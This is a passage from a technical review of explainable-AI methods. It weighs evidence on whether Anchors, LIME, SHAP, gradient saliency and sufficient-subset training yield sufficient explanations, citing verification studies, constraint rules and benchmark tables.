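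The table gives the average gap between the precision Anchors reports and the counted precision. The average counted precisions come from Ignatiev's overview. The columns don't subtract exactly, probably because of rounding.

| Dataset | Reported by Anchors | Counted, all inputs | Mean gap | Counted, near the instance | Mean gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| adult | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.34 | 0.81 | 0.20 |
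| lending | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.13 | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| recidivism | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.21 |

On the adult dataset, a rule that supposedly holds 99% of the time fails on average for a third of the combinations that match it. This is a large difference, but milder than the 80.5% of insufficient rules in the first study might suggest, because a rule can be insufficient and still hold for most of the inputs it matches.

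A counted precision of 0.67 can only be judged against the share of all possible inputs that the network assigns to the predicted class, which Narodytska and colleagues do not report. If that share is 0.5, a rule that raises it to 0.67 is informative. If it is already 0.67, the user learns nothing from the rule about the feature space as a whole.

Anchors again does best on lending, but the result is weaker than before. With boosted trees, 97% of its rules on lending were sufficient and so had a precision of exactly 1. With the networks, the average precision was 0.87. Barring counting errors, at least 13% of those rules must have been insufficient, even if every insufficient rule had a precision of zero. Anchors' near-perfect score on lending therefore seems to depend on the boosted trees as well as on the data.

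The restriction to nearby inputs helped most on adult, where the gap fell from 0.34 to 0.20. On recidivism it hardly mattered. The restriction is loose, though, since up to half of the features outside the rule may change. For example, if a rule leaves nine features free and each has four possible values, 12,826 inputs count as near the instance, and 10,206 of them (80%) differ from it in four features, the most that the limit allows. A tighter limit might shrink the gap further.

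### Where the gap comes from

Some of the gap could be counting error. Precision is a ratio of two counts, and ApproxMC3's guarantee allows each to be off by a factor of up to 1.8, so in the worst case the ratio could be off by a factor of about 3.2. The guarantee alone therefore doesn't rule out a true precision of 1 when the counted precision is 0.67.

The error in practice seems to be much smaller. In preliminary runs, Narodytska and colleagues saw errors similar to the 4% from earlier tests, including for ratios. If both counts were off by 4% in the worst directions, 0.67 could rise to about 0.72. Averaging over 300 rules should also cancel out much of the random error. Counting error therefore probably explains little of the gap, although this conclusion is based on past experience with the program rather than on its guarantee.

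Sampling error in Anchors could also contribute. Anchors chooses the rule that looks best among many candidates, which favours rules with lucky samples. Under its guarantee, each rule has a 95% chance of a true precision of at least 0.95, so the average true precision is at least 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90, even if all the other rules have a precision of zero. Sampling error could then lower the average from 0.99 to about 0.90 at worst. The counted averages for adult and recidivism are much lower than that.

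This argument assumes that the guarantee holds in practice, and Ribeiro and colleagues have some evidence that it roughly does. They computed anchors on one set of rows and measured the anchors' precision on a separate test set. For a neural network with two layers of 50 neurons, the precision was 95.6% on adult, 96.7% on lending and 93.4% on recidivism. For boosted trees, it was 96.2%, 99.3% and 94.8%. Two of the six figures are slightly below the threshold, but all six are far above the counted precisions for adult and recidivism.

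We can use these results to estimate roughly how much of each gap comes from Anchors' figures being too high. If Anchors also reported about 0.99 for the 50-neuron networks, its figures were too high by about 0.03 on adult, 0.02 on lending and 0.06 on recidivism. That is about a tenth of the 0.34 gap on adult, and about a fifth of the gaps on lending (0.13) and recidivism (0.25). The rest would come from the choice of distribution. These estimates are only indicative, because the two studies used different networks, and the test rows are real people while Anchors' samples mix one person's values with another's.

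In the loan example, the choice of distribution changes the precision of {income} from 0.98 among the lender's real customers to 0.75 when all matching applicants count equally. Both numbers are exact, so none of the 0.23 gap comes from estimation error.

The effect can be just as large in the adult dataset, which has capital gain as a feature. Suppose this feature has three values (none, low and high), 1% of people have a high gain, and the model always predicts a high income for them. For a rule that predicts a low income and doesn't mention capital gain, these people lower the precision by about one percentage point in the real data. If all combinations of feature values count equally, a third of the matching inputs have a high capital gain, so the rule's precision cannot exceed 2/3. More sampling would not help Anchors detect this, because the rows it samples from contain very few such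 people.

An older result for the adult dataset also fits this explanation. In *Nothing Else Matters*, Ribeiro and colleagues reported that two short rules covered 65% of the data with high precision, even though the model had 400 trees. The model behaved simply on the people in the dataset, but counting all feature combinations equally gives most of the weight to combinations that may never appear.

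Measuring each rule's precision on a very large new sample from Anchors' own distribution would settle the question. The difference between the new sample's precision and Anchors' reported precision would be estimation error, and the difference between the new sample's precision and the counted precision would come from the distribution. Narodytska and colleagues did not run this test.

Anyone can check the counted figures for the whole feature space without a solver by drawing random inputs that match the rule and running the network on them. Narodytska and colleagues note that this is very efficient. They used a counting program because simple sampling breaks down when other constraints, such as the neighbourhood limit, restrict the inputs.

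### Who ran the tests

Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva co-wrote both 2019 studies, and they also develop the logic-based explanations that compete with LIME and Anchors. Kuldeep Meel, a co-author of the counting study, helped create ApproxMC3. These ties don't make the results wrong, since a counterexample is easy to confirm by running the model, and Ignatiev and colleagues published their program. But the researchers also chose the standard, and requiring explanations to hold over the whole feature space favours logic-based explanations, which were built to meet that requirement. Ignatiev concedes in his overview that the negative results assume it. The favourable evidence for Anchors has the same weakness because it comes from the people who built Anchors.

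Camburu and colleagues, who did not have this conflict of interest, tested LIME and SHAP but not Anchors. They looked for cases in which an explanation is provably wrong about a real neural network. They rejected the common practice of judging explanations by whether they look reasonable to people, because networks often rely on unreasonable patterns in the data.

Camburu and colleagues used a network that predicts ratings from beer reviews and has two parts. The generator selects some words from the review, and the encoder predicts the rating from those words alone. The other words could still affect the rating by influencing the selection, which they call a handshake. For example, if the generator selected only the word "very" whenever a review contained "very good", the word "good" would affect the rating without being selected.

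To exclude handshakes, the test runs the network again on the selected words alone and keeps a review only if the network selects all of them again. The rating is then the same without the other words, so they contributed nothing to it. The review must also contain at least one selected word whose removal changes the rating by at least 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. These conditions left only about 22% of the reviews for appearance, 12% for aroma and 20% for palate.

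An explainer makes a provable mistake if it ranks a word that contributed nothing above a clearly relevant word. The mistake is worst when the word that contributed nothing is ranked first. The table shows how often each of these happened, including for L2X, a method that learns to select a fixed number of words.

| Rating | Method | Irrelevant word ranked first | At least one irrelevant word above a relevant one |
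|---|---|---|---|
| appearance | LIME | 4.2% | 24.4% |
| | SHAP | 4.7% | 16.8% |
| | L2X | 6.6% | 28.9% |
| aroma | LIME | 14.8% | 32.1% |
| | SHAP | 4.2% | 13.5% |
| | L2X | 13.0% | 31.6% |
| palate | LIME | 2.9% | 13.9% |
| | SHAP | 2.7% | 9.2% |
| | L2X | 12.8% | 29.8% |

In one review, "gorgeous" was the only clearly relevant word, but LIME and SHAP both ranked "mouthfeel" and "lacing" highest. The network was rating the palate, so a human judge could easily have accepted "mouthfeel" as a good explanation.

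These error rates are much lower than the 2019 failure rates, but the two tests measure different things. Most reviews in this test had only one or two clearly relevant words, and a method passed if it ranked no irrelevant word above them, even if it did not find a set of words that fixes the rating. The test also only covers removing the other words, whereas a verifier checks every value they could take. If someone replaced "mouthfeel" with "awful", the network might well select the new word and lower its rating.

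Camburu and colleagues add that LIME and SHAP were not designed to identify the features that a model used for a single input, which is what the test requires. Both describe how features contribute on average over many altered inputs. The paper included them because researchers already compare them with methods that are designed for this task. Both mostly did better than L2X, the only one of the three built for it.

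The results still help explain LIME's record with the verifier. If a tester keeps only as many features as a minimal sufficient set needs, each irrelevant feature ranked near the top takes the place of one that the prediction may depend on. For aroma, LIME ranked an average of 12.7 irrelevant words above a clearly relevant one.

Yalcin, Fan and Liu (2021), in *Evaluating the Correctness of Explainable AI Algorithms for Classification*, came closer to testing sufficiency. They generated strings of symbols whose correct explanations they knew. In one example, each string consists of four two-digit blocks and is positive if the same block appears more than twice. The string 11000000 is positive because the block 00 appears three times, so the correct explanation is the six zeros. Any string in the dataset that ends in six zeros is positive, whatever its first two digits are.

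SHAP found the correct symbols more often than LIME. The explanations got worse as the rules behind the strings became more complex, and they were better when the classifier was more accurate. One reason may be that the correct answer in this test describes how the strings get their labels, while LIME and SHAP explain the classifier. A classifier can give the right label for the wrong reason, and the test would then count an accurate explanation of it as a mistake.

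Yalcin and colleagues also compared LIME and SHAP on a dataset of mushrooms, using a standard classifier. The two methods disagreed about the most important feature for 1,527 of the 3,916 poisonous mushrooms (39%), and about the top two features for 70%. These disagreements don't show which method, if either, is wrong, because both could be right if several small sets of features are each enough for the prediction.

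Carmichael and Scheirer (2021), in *A Framework for Evaluating Post Hoc Feature-Additive Explainers*, used models that add up separate contributions from their features, so they could get the correct explanation from the model itself. They found that explanations can be accurate overall and still assign the wrong importance to individual features.

None of these three groups checked Anchors, so the evidence against its rules comes mainly from the 2019 authors and their collaborators, whose figures describe small models of that time. Anchors is still in use and works in much the same way. *MAnchors* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) stores partial rules and reuses them for similar inputs, which gave a speed-up of 8.74 times when explaining a language model with 8 billion parameters. It keeps the original definition of precision and the same form of guarantee. Rules are still accepted based on how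 they perform on sampled inputs, so the part of the gap that comes from the choice of distribution would remain.

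## Does gradient saliency pick out the inputs that fix a neural network's prediction?

There is no general reason to expect gradient saliency to pick out the inputs that fix a prediction, since a gradient describes only the effect of tiny changes to the inputs. A network with two inputs is enough to show how much a saliency map can differ from a verifier's result.

### When the score stops responding

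The network computes the score

s(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x₁) + 0.1·x₂

and predicts "positive" if s is above 0.5. Both inputs lie between 0 and 2. The max term is a single ReLU neuron, which outputs 1 − x₁ while x₁ is below 1 and zero after that. The score therefore rises with x₁ until x₁ reaches 1 and then stops responding to it, an effect known as saturation.

The instance (2, 1) has a score of 1.1, so the prediction is positive. The derivative for x₁ is 0, because a small change to x₁ leaves the neuron off, and the derivative for x₂ is 0.1. So saliency ranks x₂ first and gives x₁ no importance.

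A verifier would give the opposite result. With x₁ held at 2, the score is 1 + 0.1·x₂, which never falls below 1, so {x₁} is a minimal sufficient set. With x₂ held at 1, setting x₁ to 0 lowers the score to 0.1, so {x₂} is insufficient. Bassan and Katz (2022) prove in *Towards Formal XAI* that a feature that can change the prediction by itself belongs to every sufficient set. Here x₁ is such a feature, so every sufficient set contains it, even though its saliency is zero.

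Saturation is a known weakness of saliency in larger networks too. *DANCE* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2020) lists it among the situations in which many saliency methods perform poorly.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) describes two variants of the gradient as ways to address saturation. One multiplies the gradient by the input. In the example, this gives 0 × 2 = 0 for x₁ and 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 for x₂, so x₂ still ranks first.

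The other variant, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline input, which represents the absence of the features, to the instance. It then multiplies each input's average gradient by that input's change from the baseline. From the baseline (0, 0), x₁ affects the score along the first half of the line, so it gets 2 × 0.5 = 1, while x₂ gets 0.1, correctly ranking x₁ above x₂. From the baseline (1, 0), the neuron is off along the whole line, and x₁ gets 0 again.

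SmoothGrad, a third variant, averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input. With a noise standard deviation of 0.5, x₁ falls below 1 in only 2.3% of the copies, so its average derivative is 0.023, still less than 0.1. With a standard deviation of 1, the average is 0.16 and x₁ ranks first. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad can find the sufficient set here, but only if the user happens to choose a suitable baseline or noise level.

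### What the sanity checks tested

The best-known test of saliency maps comes from the same 2018 paper. Adebayo and colleagues worried that people accepted maps because they looked convincing, and showed that an edge detector, which uses neither a model nor training data, produces pictures very similar to some saliency maps. This test did not address sufficiency.

The parameter test replaces a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compares the saliency maps before and after. A map that hardly changes cannot depend much on what the network learned. The data test trains a second network on the same inputs with shuffled labels, until it has memorised more than 95% of them, and compares its maps with those of the original network.

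Plain gradients and Grad-CAM, which uses the gradient at the last convolutional layer, passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, failed. Its maps barely changed no matter how many layers had random weights.

Adebayo and colleagues randomized the weights of an image network block by block. The outline of a bird was still visible in the integrated gradients maps after several blocks, probably because the method multiplies by the input image. But when they included the signs of the values in the comparison, the correlation with the original map fell to zero almost immediately.

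A method can pass these tests and still miss the sufficient set. The gradient in the two-input example changes whenever the weights do, so it would pass the parameter test, but its top feature is insufficient. An explanation that always lists every input is sufficient for any network but fails the parameter test because it never changes. The 2018 results are good evidence against guided backpropagation, but the pass for plain gradients rules out only one kind of error.

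A follow-up, *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods* (2021), measured how well saliency maps overlap the image regions a network should rely on. The overlap fell as the network's reasoning became more complex, across several architectures and also in networks trained to resist small adversarial changes. Plain gradients did somewhat better on the adversarially trained networks, though only when the reasoning was simple.

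### Three ways to treat the other inputs

The 2019 tests of LIME and Anchors on boosted trees let the remaining features take any value. For an image, that includes pictures that look like static. Researchers who work with neural networks often use a narrower test. In *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons*, Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025) sort these tests into three groups, which all hold a set of inputs at the instance's values but treat the other inputs differently.

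Baseline sufficiency sets the other inputs to one fixed value, such as black for pixels or, for text, the special mask token that the language model BERT uses for a hidden word. Checking it takes a single run of the network.

Sampled sufficiency is the kind that Anchors aims for: the precision under a chosen distribution must be at least 1 − δ.

Neighbourhood sufficiency lets the other inputs vary as long as the perturbed input stays within a distance ε of the original instance. Proving it requires a verifier, and *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) states the condition as a query for existing network verifiers.

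The set {x₂} from the two-input network passes some of these tests and fails others. In the table, x₂ stays at 1 and only the treatment of x₁ changes.

| Treatment of x₁ | Outcome | Is {x₂} sufficient? |
|---|---|---|
| baseline of 0 | score 0.1 | no |
| baseline of 1 | score 1.1 | yes |
| drawn evenly from 0 to 2 | positive 80% of the time | only if the threshold is 0.8 or lower |
| at most 1 away from the instance | score 1.1 throughout | yes |
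| any value from 0 to 2 | score can drop to 0.1 | no |

With a distance of 1, the empty set would also pass, because the network classifies no input that close to (2, 1) as negative. Passing a neighbourhood test is therefore little evidence that the chosen inputs matter, unless the prediction could change within the neighbourhood if they were not held fixed.

The same thing happens with images. For a white handwritten 3 on a black background, the set of stroke pixels always passes under a black baseline, because blacking out the background gives back the original image. It may well fail if the background pixels take random values. A set containing only background pixels probably passes in a small neighbourhood, where the strokes can fade only slightly, but probably fails under a black baseline, which erases the digit.

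A baseline also favours some features over others. Hsieh, Yeh and colleagues (2020) point out in *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis* that a black baseline makes bright pixels look important, so an explanation can leave out a black dog. In their tests, integrated gradients and SHAP, both run with a baseline of zero, scored much better with a scoring baseline close to zero than with one near the other end of the range.

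### Networks that output their own sufficient sets

Bassan and colleagues compare explanation methods under all three meanings. They also prove that finding the smallest sufficient set for a ReLU network is NP-complete under the baseline meaning, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly. The problem is even harder under the neighbourhood meaning, and even approximating the smallest size is hard. They therefore train the network to output a small sufficient set along with its prediction.

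They call this sufficient subset training, or SST. The network has a second output with one number between 0 and 1 for each input feature, and the features that score at least 0.5 form the explanation. During training, each example goes through the network twice, once as it is and once with the features outside the explanation replaced. The training loss has three parts:

loss = prediction error + λ · faithfulness error + ξ · size of the explanation.

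The faithfulness error is large when the second pass gives a different class from the first. The size term is necessary because the set of all features is always sufficient. The replacement values depend on which meaning of sufficiency the user wants. They can be a baseline, random draws or the result of an adversarial attack, which looks for nearby values of the free features that change the network's prediction.

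The researchers tested SST on three image datasets. They used a small network with two hidden layers for MNIST (handwritten digits), and the larger ResNet18 and ResNet50 for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet (photographs). For comparison, they trained ordinary networks and explained their predictions with Anchors, SIS (which searches for small sufficient subsets of the input) and gradient search (which uses gradients to optimise a mask over the image). They did not test plain saliency, which is different from gradient search.

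The table shows how often each explanation stayed sufficient in a neighbourhood where a pixel could change by up to 0.12, about an eighth of its full range.

| Dataset | Method | Share of image kept | Still sufficient | Seconds per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Anchors | 8.98% | 97.51% | 0.11 |
| | SIS | 2.35% | 98.08% | 4.34 |
| | gradient search | 40.36% | 97.56% | 1.13 |
| | SST | 1.42% | 99.28% | about 10⁻⁶ |
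| CIFAR-10 | Anchors | 20.88% | 86.47% | 0.8 |
| | SIS | 0.87% | 84.64% | 195.25 |
| | gradient search | 60.7% | 92.41% | 14.61 |
| | SST | 12.99% | 90.43% | about 10⁻⁵ |
| ImageNet | Anchors | 20.29% | 88.94% | 118.6 |
| | SIS | 0.15% | 77.32% | 262.42 |
| | gradient search | 78.97% | 90.92% | 266.5 |
| | SST | 0.46% | 80.88% | about 10⁻⁴ |

SST is extremely fast because it produces the explanation along with the prediction. Its sets are small, but on ImageNet they failed more often than the much larger sets from Anchors and gradient search. Gradient search's sets failed least often on both photograph datasets, but they included most of the image.

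Most of the computation SST requires happens during training. Training against the attack took about six times as long as ordinary training on MNIST and about four times as long on ImageNet. Accuracy rose by 0.15 points on MNIST, but fell by 1.96 on CIFAR-10 and 4.7 on ImageNet. The comparison also involves different networks, since SST explains networks trained to have small sufficient sets, so it can't explain a network already in use.

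Bassan and colleagues tested the same pixel sets on MNIST under all three meanings. The last three rows show SST networks, each trained for a different one.

| Method | Share of image kept | Neighbourhood | Sampled | Black baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 8.98% | 97.51% | 91.06% | 16.06% |
| SIS | 2.35% | 98.08% | 90.72% | 46.1% |
| gradient search | 40.36% | 97.56% | 94.11% | 16.72% |
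| SST, neighbourhood | 1.42% | 99.28% | 99.32% | 11.82% |
| SST, sampled | 0.65% | 98.85% | 99.11% | 8.16% |
| SST, baseline | 23.69% | 98.91% | 98.38% | 96.52% |

The SST network trained for small changes to the image selects about 11 of the 784 pixels. Keeping these fixed almost always preserves the prediction when the other pixels change slightly, but only 11.82% of the time when they turn black, which is about the rate expected from guessing among ten digits. Preserving the prediction when the other pixels turn black takes about 186 pixels.

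### How far to trust these figures

The neighbourhood figures are upper bounds because they come from an attack rather than a verifier, and a counterexample may exist even when the attack finds none. The attack starts at a random point in the neighbourhood and takes ten steps in the direction given by the gradient, so saturation can make it fail too. If x₂ is held at 1 in the two-input network and the attack starts with x₁ above 1, the gradient for x₁ is zero, so the attack never moves and misses the counterexample at x₁ = 0.

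There is a sign of this in the MNIST table. A perfect attack on a neighbourhood would find a counterexample whenever random sampling of the same neighbourhood does, so the sampled share should be at least as high as the neighbourhood share. For Anchors, SIS and gradient search, it is three to seven points lower. Bassan and colleagues say that both tests stayed within a bounded neighbourhood. Either the samples ranged more widely than the attack did, or the attack missed counterexamples that random sampling found.

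It is also surprising that SIS could keep an ordinary CIFAR-10 network's prediction unchanged 84.64% of the time by fixing less than 1% of the image, since small changes easily fool such networks. It would help to know how often the attack succeeds when no pixels are fixed, but none of the paper's tables gives that figure.

Results for larger changes are much worse. In another CIFAR-10 experiment, the researchers trained SST with random values drawn from the full range of each pixel. The explanations kept 50.75% of the image but were sufficient only 15.95% of the time. When the random values stayed within 0.12 of the original, the explanations kept 9.40% of the image and were sufficient 87.92% of the time. Training may simply have worked badly in the harder setting. Still, a high score within a small neighbourhood is weak evidence that explanations would pass the test over the whole feature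 space that the 2019 studies applied to Anchors.

The text experiments used BERT to classify IMDB film reviews as positive or negative, and to decide whether one sentence in an SNLI pair follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. They kept some words fixed and replaced the rest with either random words or the mask token.

| Dataset | Method | Share of text kept | Sufficient, random words | Sufficient, mask token |
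|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | Anchors | 1.12% | 89.1% | 39.6% |
| | Anchors, similar words | 1.16% | 89.14% | 23.37% |
| | SIS | 22.57% | 88.97% | 97.89% |
| | SST, random words | 49.7% | 95.67% | 77.7% |
| | SST, mask token | 28.96% | 75.7% | 98.05% |
| SNLI | Anchors | 10% | 35.24% | 40.24% |
| | Anchors, similar words | 18% | 28.55% | 33.94% |
| | SIS | 12.74% | 44.84% | 49.29% |
| | SST, random words | 53.69% | 95.35% | 93.12% |
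| | SST, mask token | 39% | 44.81% | 95.88% |

On SNLI, rules from Anchors did about as well as guessing among three classes. Anchors tests its rules with its own way of replacing words, so a rule can meet its threshold there and fail under this test. It was also slow, exceeding the ten-minute limit on 20.05% of IMDB reviews. SST took about a thousandth of a second and reduced accuracy by less than one point on either task, but its explanations were long, covering about half of the text with random words.

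SST's explanations for IMDB show how the definition of sufficiency changes what a reader sees. For a negative review, the explanation included isolated words such as "don't" and "off" when the other words were replaced with a mask token. It had longer phrases, such as "wandering off the tv", when they were replaced with random words, because random words can push the prediction towards positive and the explanation has to outweigh them.

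### Tests of the gradient itself

There are few formal tests of plain gradients, integrated gradients and Grad-CAM. None of the studies discussed here used a verifier to check whether the top pixels of a saliency map fix the prediction, although some came close.

Hsieh and colleagues came closest to testing this for plain gradients. They fixed the top K features of an explanation and looked for the smallest change to the other features that alters the prediction. The fixed features are sufficient for any change smaller than that. In the two-input network, the smallest such change is 1.6 when x₂ is fixed, since the prediction changes once x₁ reaches 0.4. When x₁ is fixed, no change to x₂ alters the prediction.

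They repeated this for different values of K and combined the results into one score per method, averaged over 100 examples. They used an attack because verifiers were too slow and their bounds were often too loose, so the scores are based on upper bounds of the true distances. Higher scores are better, and the scales differ between datasets.

| Dataset | Random ranking | SHAP | Integrated gradients | Plain gradient | Greedy-AS |
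|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 64.44 | 75.48 | 85.98 | 88.00 | 98.01 |
| ImageNet | 17.98 | 18.25 | 26.01 | 27.13 | 31.62 |
| Yahoo! Answers (text) | 1.71 | 1.81 | 1.86 | 1.97 | 2.13 |

Greedy-AS, Hsieh and colleagues' own method, searches for sets of inputs that do well on this measure. On all three datasets, plain gradients scored 60% to 70% of the way from a random ranking to Greedy-AS, and beat both SHAP and integrated gradients. Hsieh and colleagues suspect that this is because plain gradients do not need a baseline.

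There may be a simpler reason. Under the linear approximation behind saliency maps, if the free inputs can move by a total distance ε, the score can fall by at most

ε · √(sum of the squared derivatives of the free inputs).

Fixing the inputs with the largest derivatives, which saliency ranks first, makes the possible fall in the score as small as possible. With derivatives of 4, 2 and 1, fixing the first input leaves a possible fall of 2.2 per unit of distance, while fixing the last leaves 4.5. So when a prediction depends on a single score and the linear approximation holds up to the point where the class changes, the top K pixels of a saliency map are the best K pixels to fix. This is also why such rankings can help a verifier decide which inputs to try dropping first. The argument breaks down at larger distances, as in the saturated example.

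Fel, Ducoffe and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Lie to Me! Robust and Efficient Explainability with Verified Perturbation Analysis*, used a verifier to build explanations of their own. Their method, EVA, calculates guaranteed bounds on how far a rival class's score can exceed the predicted class's score anywhere in a neighbourhood of the input. It then recalculates the bound with a group of pixels held fixed and uses the drop as the measure of that group's importance. For ImageNet, they had to estimate some of the bounds by sampling, which gives up the guarantee.

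One test compared EVA with Saliency, integrated gradients and Grad-CAM by measuring how small a change to only the top-ranked pixels can alter the prediction, so a smaller value is better. Saliency scored 0.071 on MNIST and 0.026 on CIFAR-10, almost the same as EVA's 0.069 and 0.025, while integrated gradients scored 0.154 and Grad-CAM 0.195 on CIFAR-10. This test varies the marked pixels and holds the others fixed, whereas a sufficiency test does the reverse. It also relied on an attack.

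Plain gradients do worse when the other features are masked out. *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing* (Xue, Alur and Wong, 2023) calls an explanation stable if the prediction stays the same when any further features of the instance are revealed. In one example, an image network recognised a goldfish from the top 25% of features chosen by SHAP, but revealing one more patch changed the prediction to an axolotl. *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (Jin, Xue and colleagues, 2025) shows a similar failure for LIME, where revealing three extra features changed the prediction from sea turtle to coral reef. Both images keep every feature in the explanation, so both are counterexamples to the claim that the explanation fixes the prediction over the whole feature space.

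Checking every possible addition is infeasible, so Xue and colleagues modify the network to make stability provable. They run it on many copies of the input with features dropped at random, and average the outputs. If each feature is kept with probability λ, revealing one more feature can change a class probability by at most λ. The prediction then survives the addition of up to

r = (top probability − second probability) / 2λ

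features. With probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2 and λ = 1/8, r is 1.6, so one extra feature is safe. The guarantee covers the averaged network, not the original, and heavy averaging lowers accuracy.

Jin and colleagues avoid this computation by sampling additions and estimating how often the prediction survives. If 22 random additions in a row leave it unchanged, one can be 90% confident that at most 10% of additions would change it. As with Anchors, this limits how common counterexamples can be but doesn't rule them out.

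Xue and colleagues also compared explanation methods by adding features in ranked order until the prediction was stable enough. SHAP tended to need fewer features than plain gradients, the reverse of what Hsieh and colleagues found for small changes. This may be because masking removes features and SHAP estimates the effect of removing them, while a gradient only describes the effect of small changes.

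## Is it fair to demand that an explanation hold for every input?

An explanation fails the strict test if a single input anywhere in the feature space contradicts it. Critics object that the feature space contains inputs that cannot occur, and a counterexample may be one of them. They also object that LIME and saliency were never meant to find sufficient sets of features, and that Anchors was meant to find only sets that are sufficient with high probability.

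### Unmarried husbands

Yu and colleagues illustrate the problem of impossible inputs with a toy model for the *adult* census data. The model is a decision list, a series of rules in which the first one that applies gives the prediction:

1. If the person is married, predict a high income.
2. Otherwise, if the person is male and not a husband, predict a low income.
3. Otherwise, predict a high income.

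The second rule applies to a separated man whose relationship entry is "not in family", so the model predicts a low income. Over the whole feature space, his only minimal sufficient set is marital status, relationship and sex. Marital status is needed because married people get a high prediction, and sex is needed because a separated woman gets one too. Relationship is needed only because the feature space also includes a separated man listed as a husband, who would get a high prediction from the third rule. In the handful of records behind the example, every husband is married. If that is always true, no separated man is listed as a husband, and marital status and sex are enough.

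Yu and colleagues therefore redefined sufficiency to consider only inputs that obey a list of rules about which values can occur together. Inputs that break a rule no longer count as counterexamples. Gorji and Rubin had proposed the same idea for small yes-or-no classifiers, and Yu and colleagues extended it to any model that a solver can handle.

Yu and colleagues prove that every sufficient set that is minimal without the rules contains one that is minimal with them. But the rules can also create minimal sets that share no features with the old ones. The paper's example of this has the same form as the example of the lender who approves anyone with at least two of high income, low debt and long employment.

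Suppose a broker screens the lender's applicants, so that everyone with short employment has a high income and low debt. For our applicant with short employment, {employment} is now a minimal sufficient set for approval, even though the model counts short employment against her. This explanation is true, but it mostly reflects the broker's screening. If the screening stops, the explanation becomes false even though the model hasn't changed.

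### Testing the heuristics with mined rules

Yu and colleagues extract the rules from training data. Their program removes the class column and treats one value of one feature, such as "married", as the class to predict. A solver lists short if-then rules for that value that no training record breaks, such as "if husband, then married". The program then repeats this for the other values and features. It skips rules that are logically equivalent to earlier ones, such as "if male and not a husband, then not married" when it already has "if married and male, then husband".

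The main experiments used only rules that involve at most five feature values, which left an average of 1,964 rules per dataset. Mining took less than 30 seconds for 59 of the 62 datasets.

The 62 datasets are versions of 24 public ones, made by cutting numeric features into four, five or six bands, so they are not 62 independent tests. For each version, Yu and colleagues trained a decision list, a boosted tree model with 25 trees per class, and a binarized neural network, with average test accuracies of 76%, 76% and 80% respectively. The table shows the share of explanations that were sufficient.

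| Method | Decision lists, no rules | Decision lists, with rules | Boosted trees, no rules | Boosted trees, with rules | Binarized networks, no rules | Binarized networks, with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 6.06% | 31.06% | 38.26% | 60.63% | 8.2% | 47.88% |
| SHAP | 49.47% | 91.72% | 72.89% | 93.75% | 58.89% | 95.0% |
| Anchors | 24.03% | 73.85% | 13.85% | 73.0% | 6.57% | 70.1% |

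If an explanation fails without the rules but passes with them, all its counterexamples break a rule. On boosted trees, 86% of Anchors' explanations failed without the rules and 27% failed with them, so more than two thirds of those that failed without the rules had counterexamples only among the excluded inputs. Across the three kinds of model, the rules removed 77% to 88% of SHAP's failures, about two thirds of Anchors' and 27% to 43% of LIME's.

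Impossible inputs may account for most of the failures of SHAP and Anchors in this study. But even with rules to exclude such inputs, more than a quarter of Anchors' explanations and between 39% and 69% of LIME's were insufficient. Some of these failures may also be unfair, because the rules cover only patterns with no exceptions in the training data, so very odd combinations can still count as counterexamples.

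The improvement is weak evidence that the rules are good. Rules can never make a sufficient explanation insufficient, so even arbitrary rules could not have lowered these percentages.

Rules also shorten the explanations that a solver finds. The table gives the average size of the smallest sufficient sets, first without and then with rules.

| Dataset | Decision lists | Boosted trees | Binarized networks |
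|---|---|---|---|
| adult | 7.46 → 3.65 | 5.02 → 2.84 | 7.51 → 3.00 |
| compas | 5.65 → 3.74 | 3.91 → 3.09 | 4.40 → 2.79 |
| lending | 5.30 → 4.30 | 1.99 → 1.80 | 4.36 → 2.49 |
| recidivism | 9.51 → 5.58 | 6.04 → 4.04 | 7.01 → 4.01 |

Most of the heuristic explanations that passed still included unnecessary features, and the rules made more features unnecessary. In the toy example, the rule about husbands makes at least one feature unnecessary in the otherwise minimal set of marital status, relationship and sex.

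The researchers also measured the smallest number of features that must change to alter a prediction. On the same four datasets, changing one feature was nearly always enough to alter a decision list's prediction, with averages of 1.00 to 1.01. When the rules were applied, these averages rose to between 1.15 and 1.60, and the average for boosted trees on adult rose from 1.10 to 2.13. Many of the single changes that altered a prediction must therefore have produced combinations that the rules exclude, such as a husband who is single.

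The rules added almost nothing to the time a solver needs. The table gives the average time in milliseconds per explanation. The solver's explanations are minimal sufficient sets.

| Model | Solver, no rules | Solver, with rules | LIME | SHAP | Anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| decision lists | 2 | 1 | 3,755 | 42,555 | 3,800 |
| boosted trees | 80 | 82 | 98 | 6 | 351 |
| binarized networks | 196 | 152 | 15,607 | 183,058 | 11,384 |

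The solver was faster than LIME and Anchors on all three kinds of model. SHAP was fastest on boosted trees, probably because it has a special algorithm for trees. All of these models are small, which favours the solver.

### When a mined rule is false

A false rule can hide a real counterexample. In one of their examples, Yu and colleagues apply to the toy model the single rule that a man who is "not in family" must be separated. Under this rule, relationship and sex are enough to explain why the model predicts a low income for the separated man. But a married man may live apart from his family. He matches this explanation and the model predicts a high income for him, but the rule excludes him from the check. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their results are more realistic than the earlier ones only if the rules are valid.

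The rules' average accuracy on held-out data was about 99%, but this figure can make them look more reliable than they are. A rule's accuracy is the share of all test records that don't break it, including records it doesn't apply to. If only 1% of records were of men who are not in a family, the rule that such men must be separated would be 99% accurate even if it were wrong about all of them.

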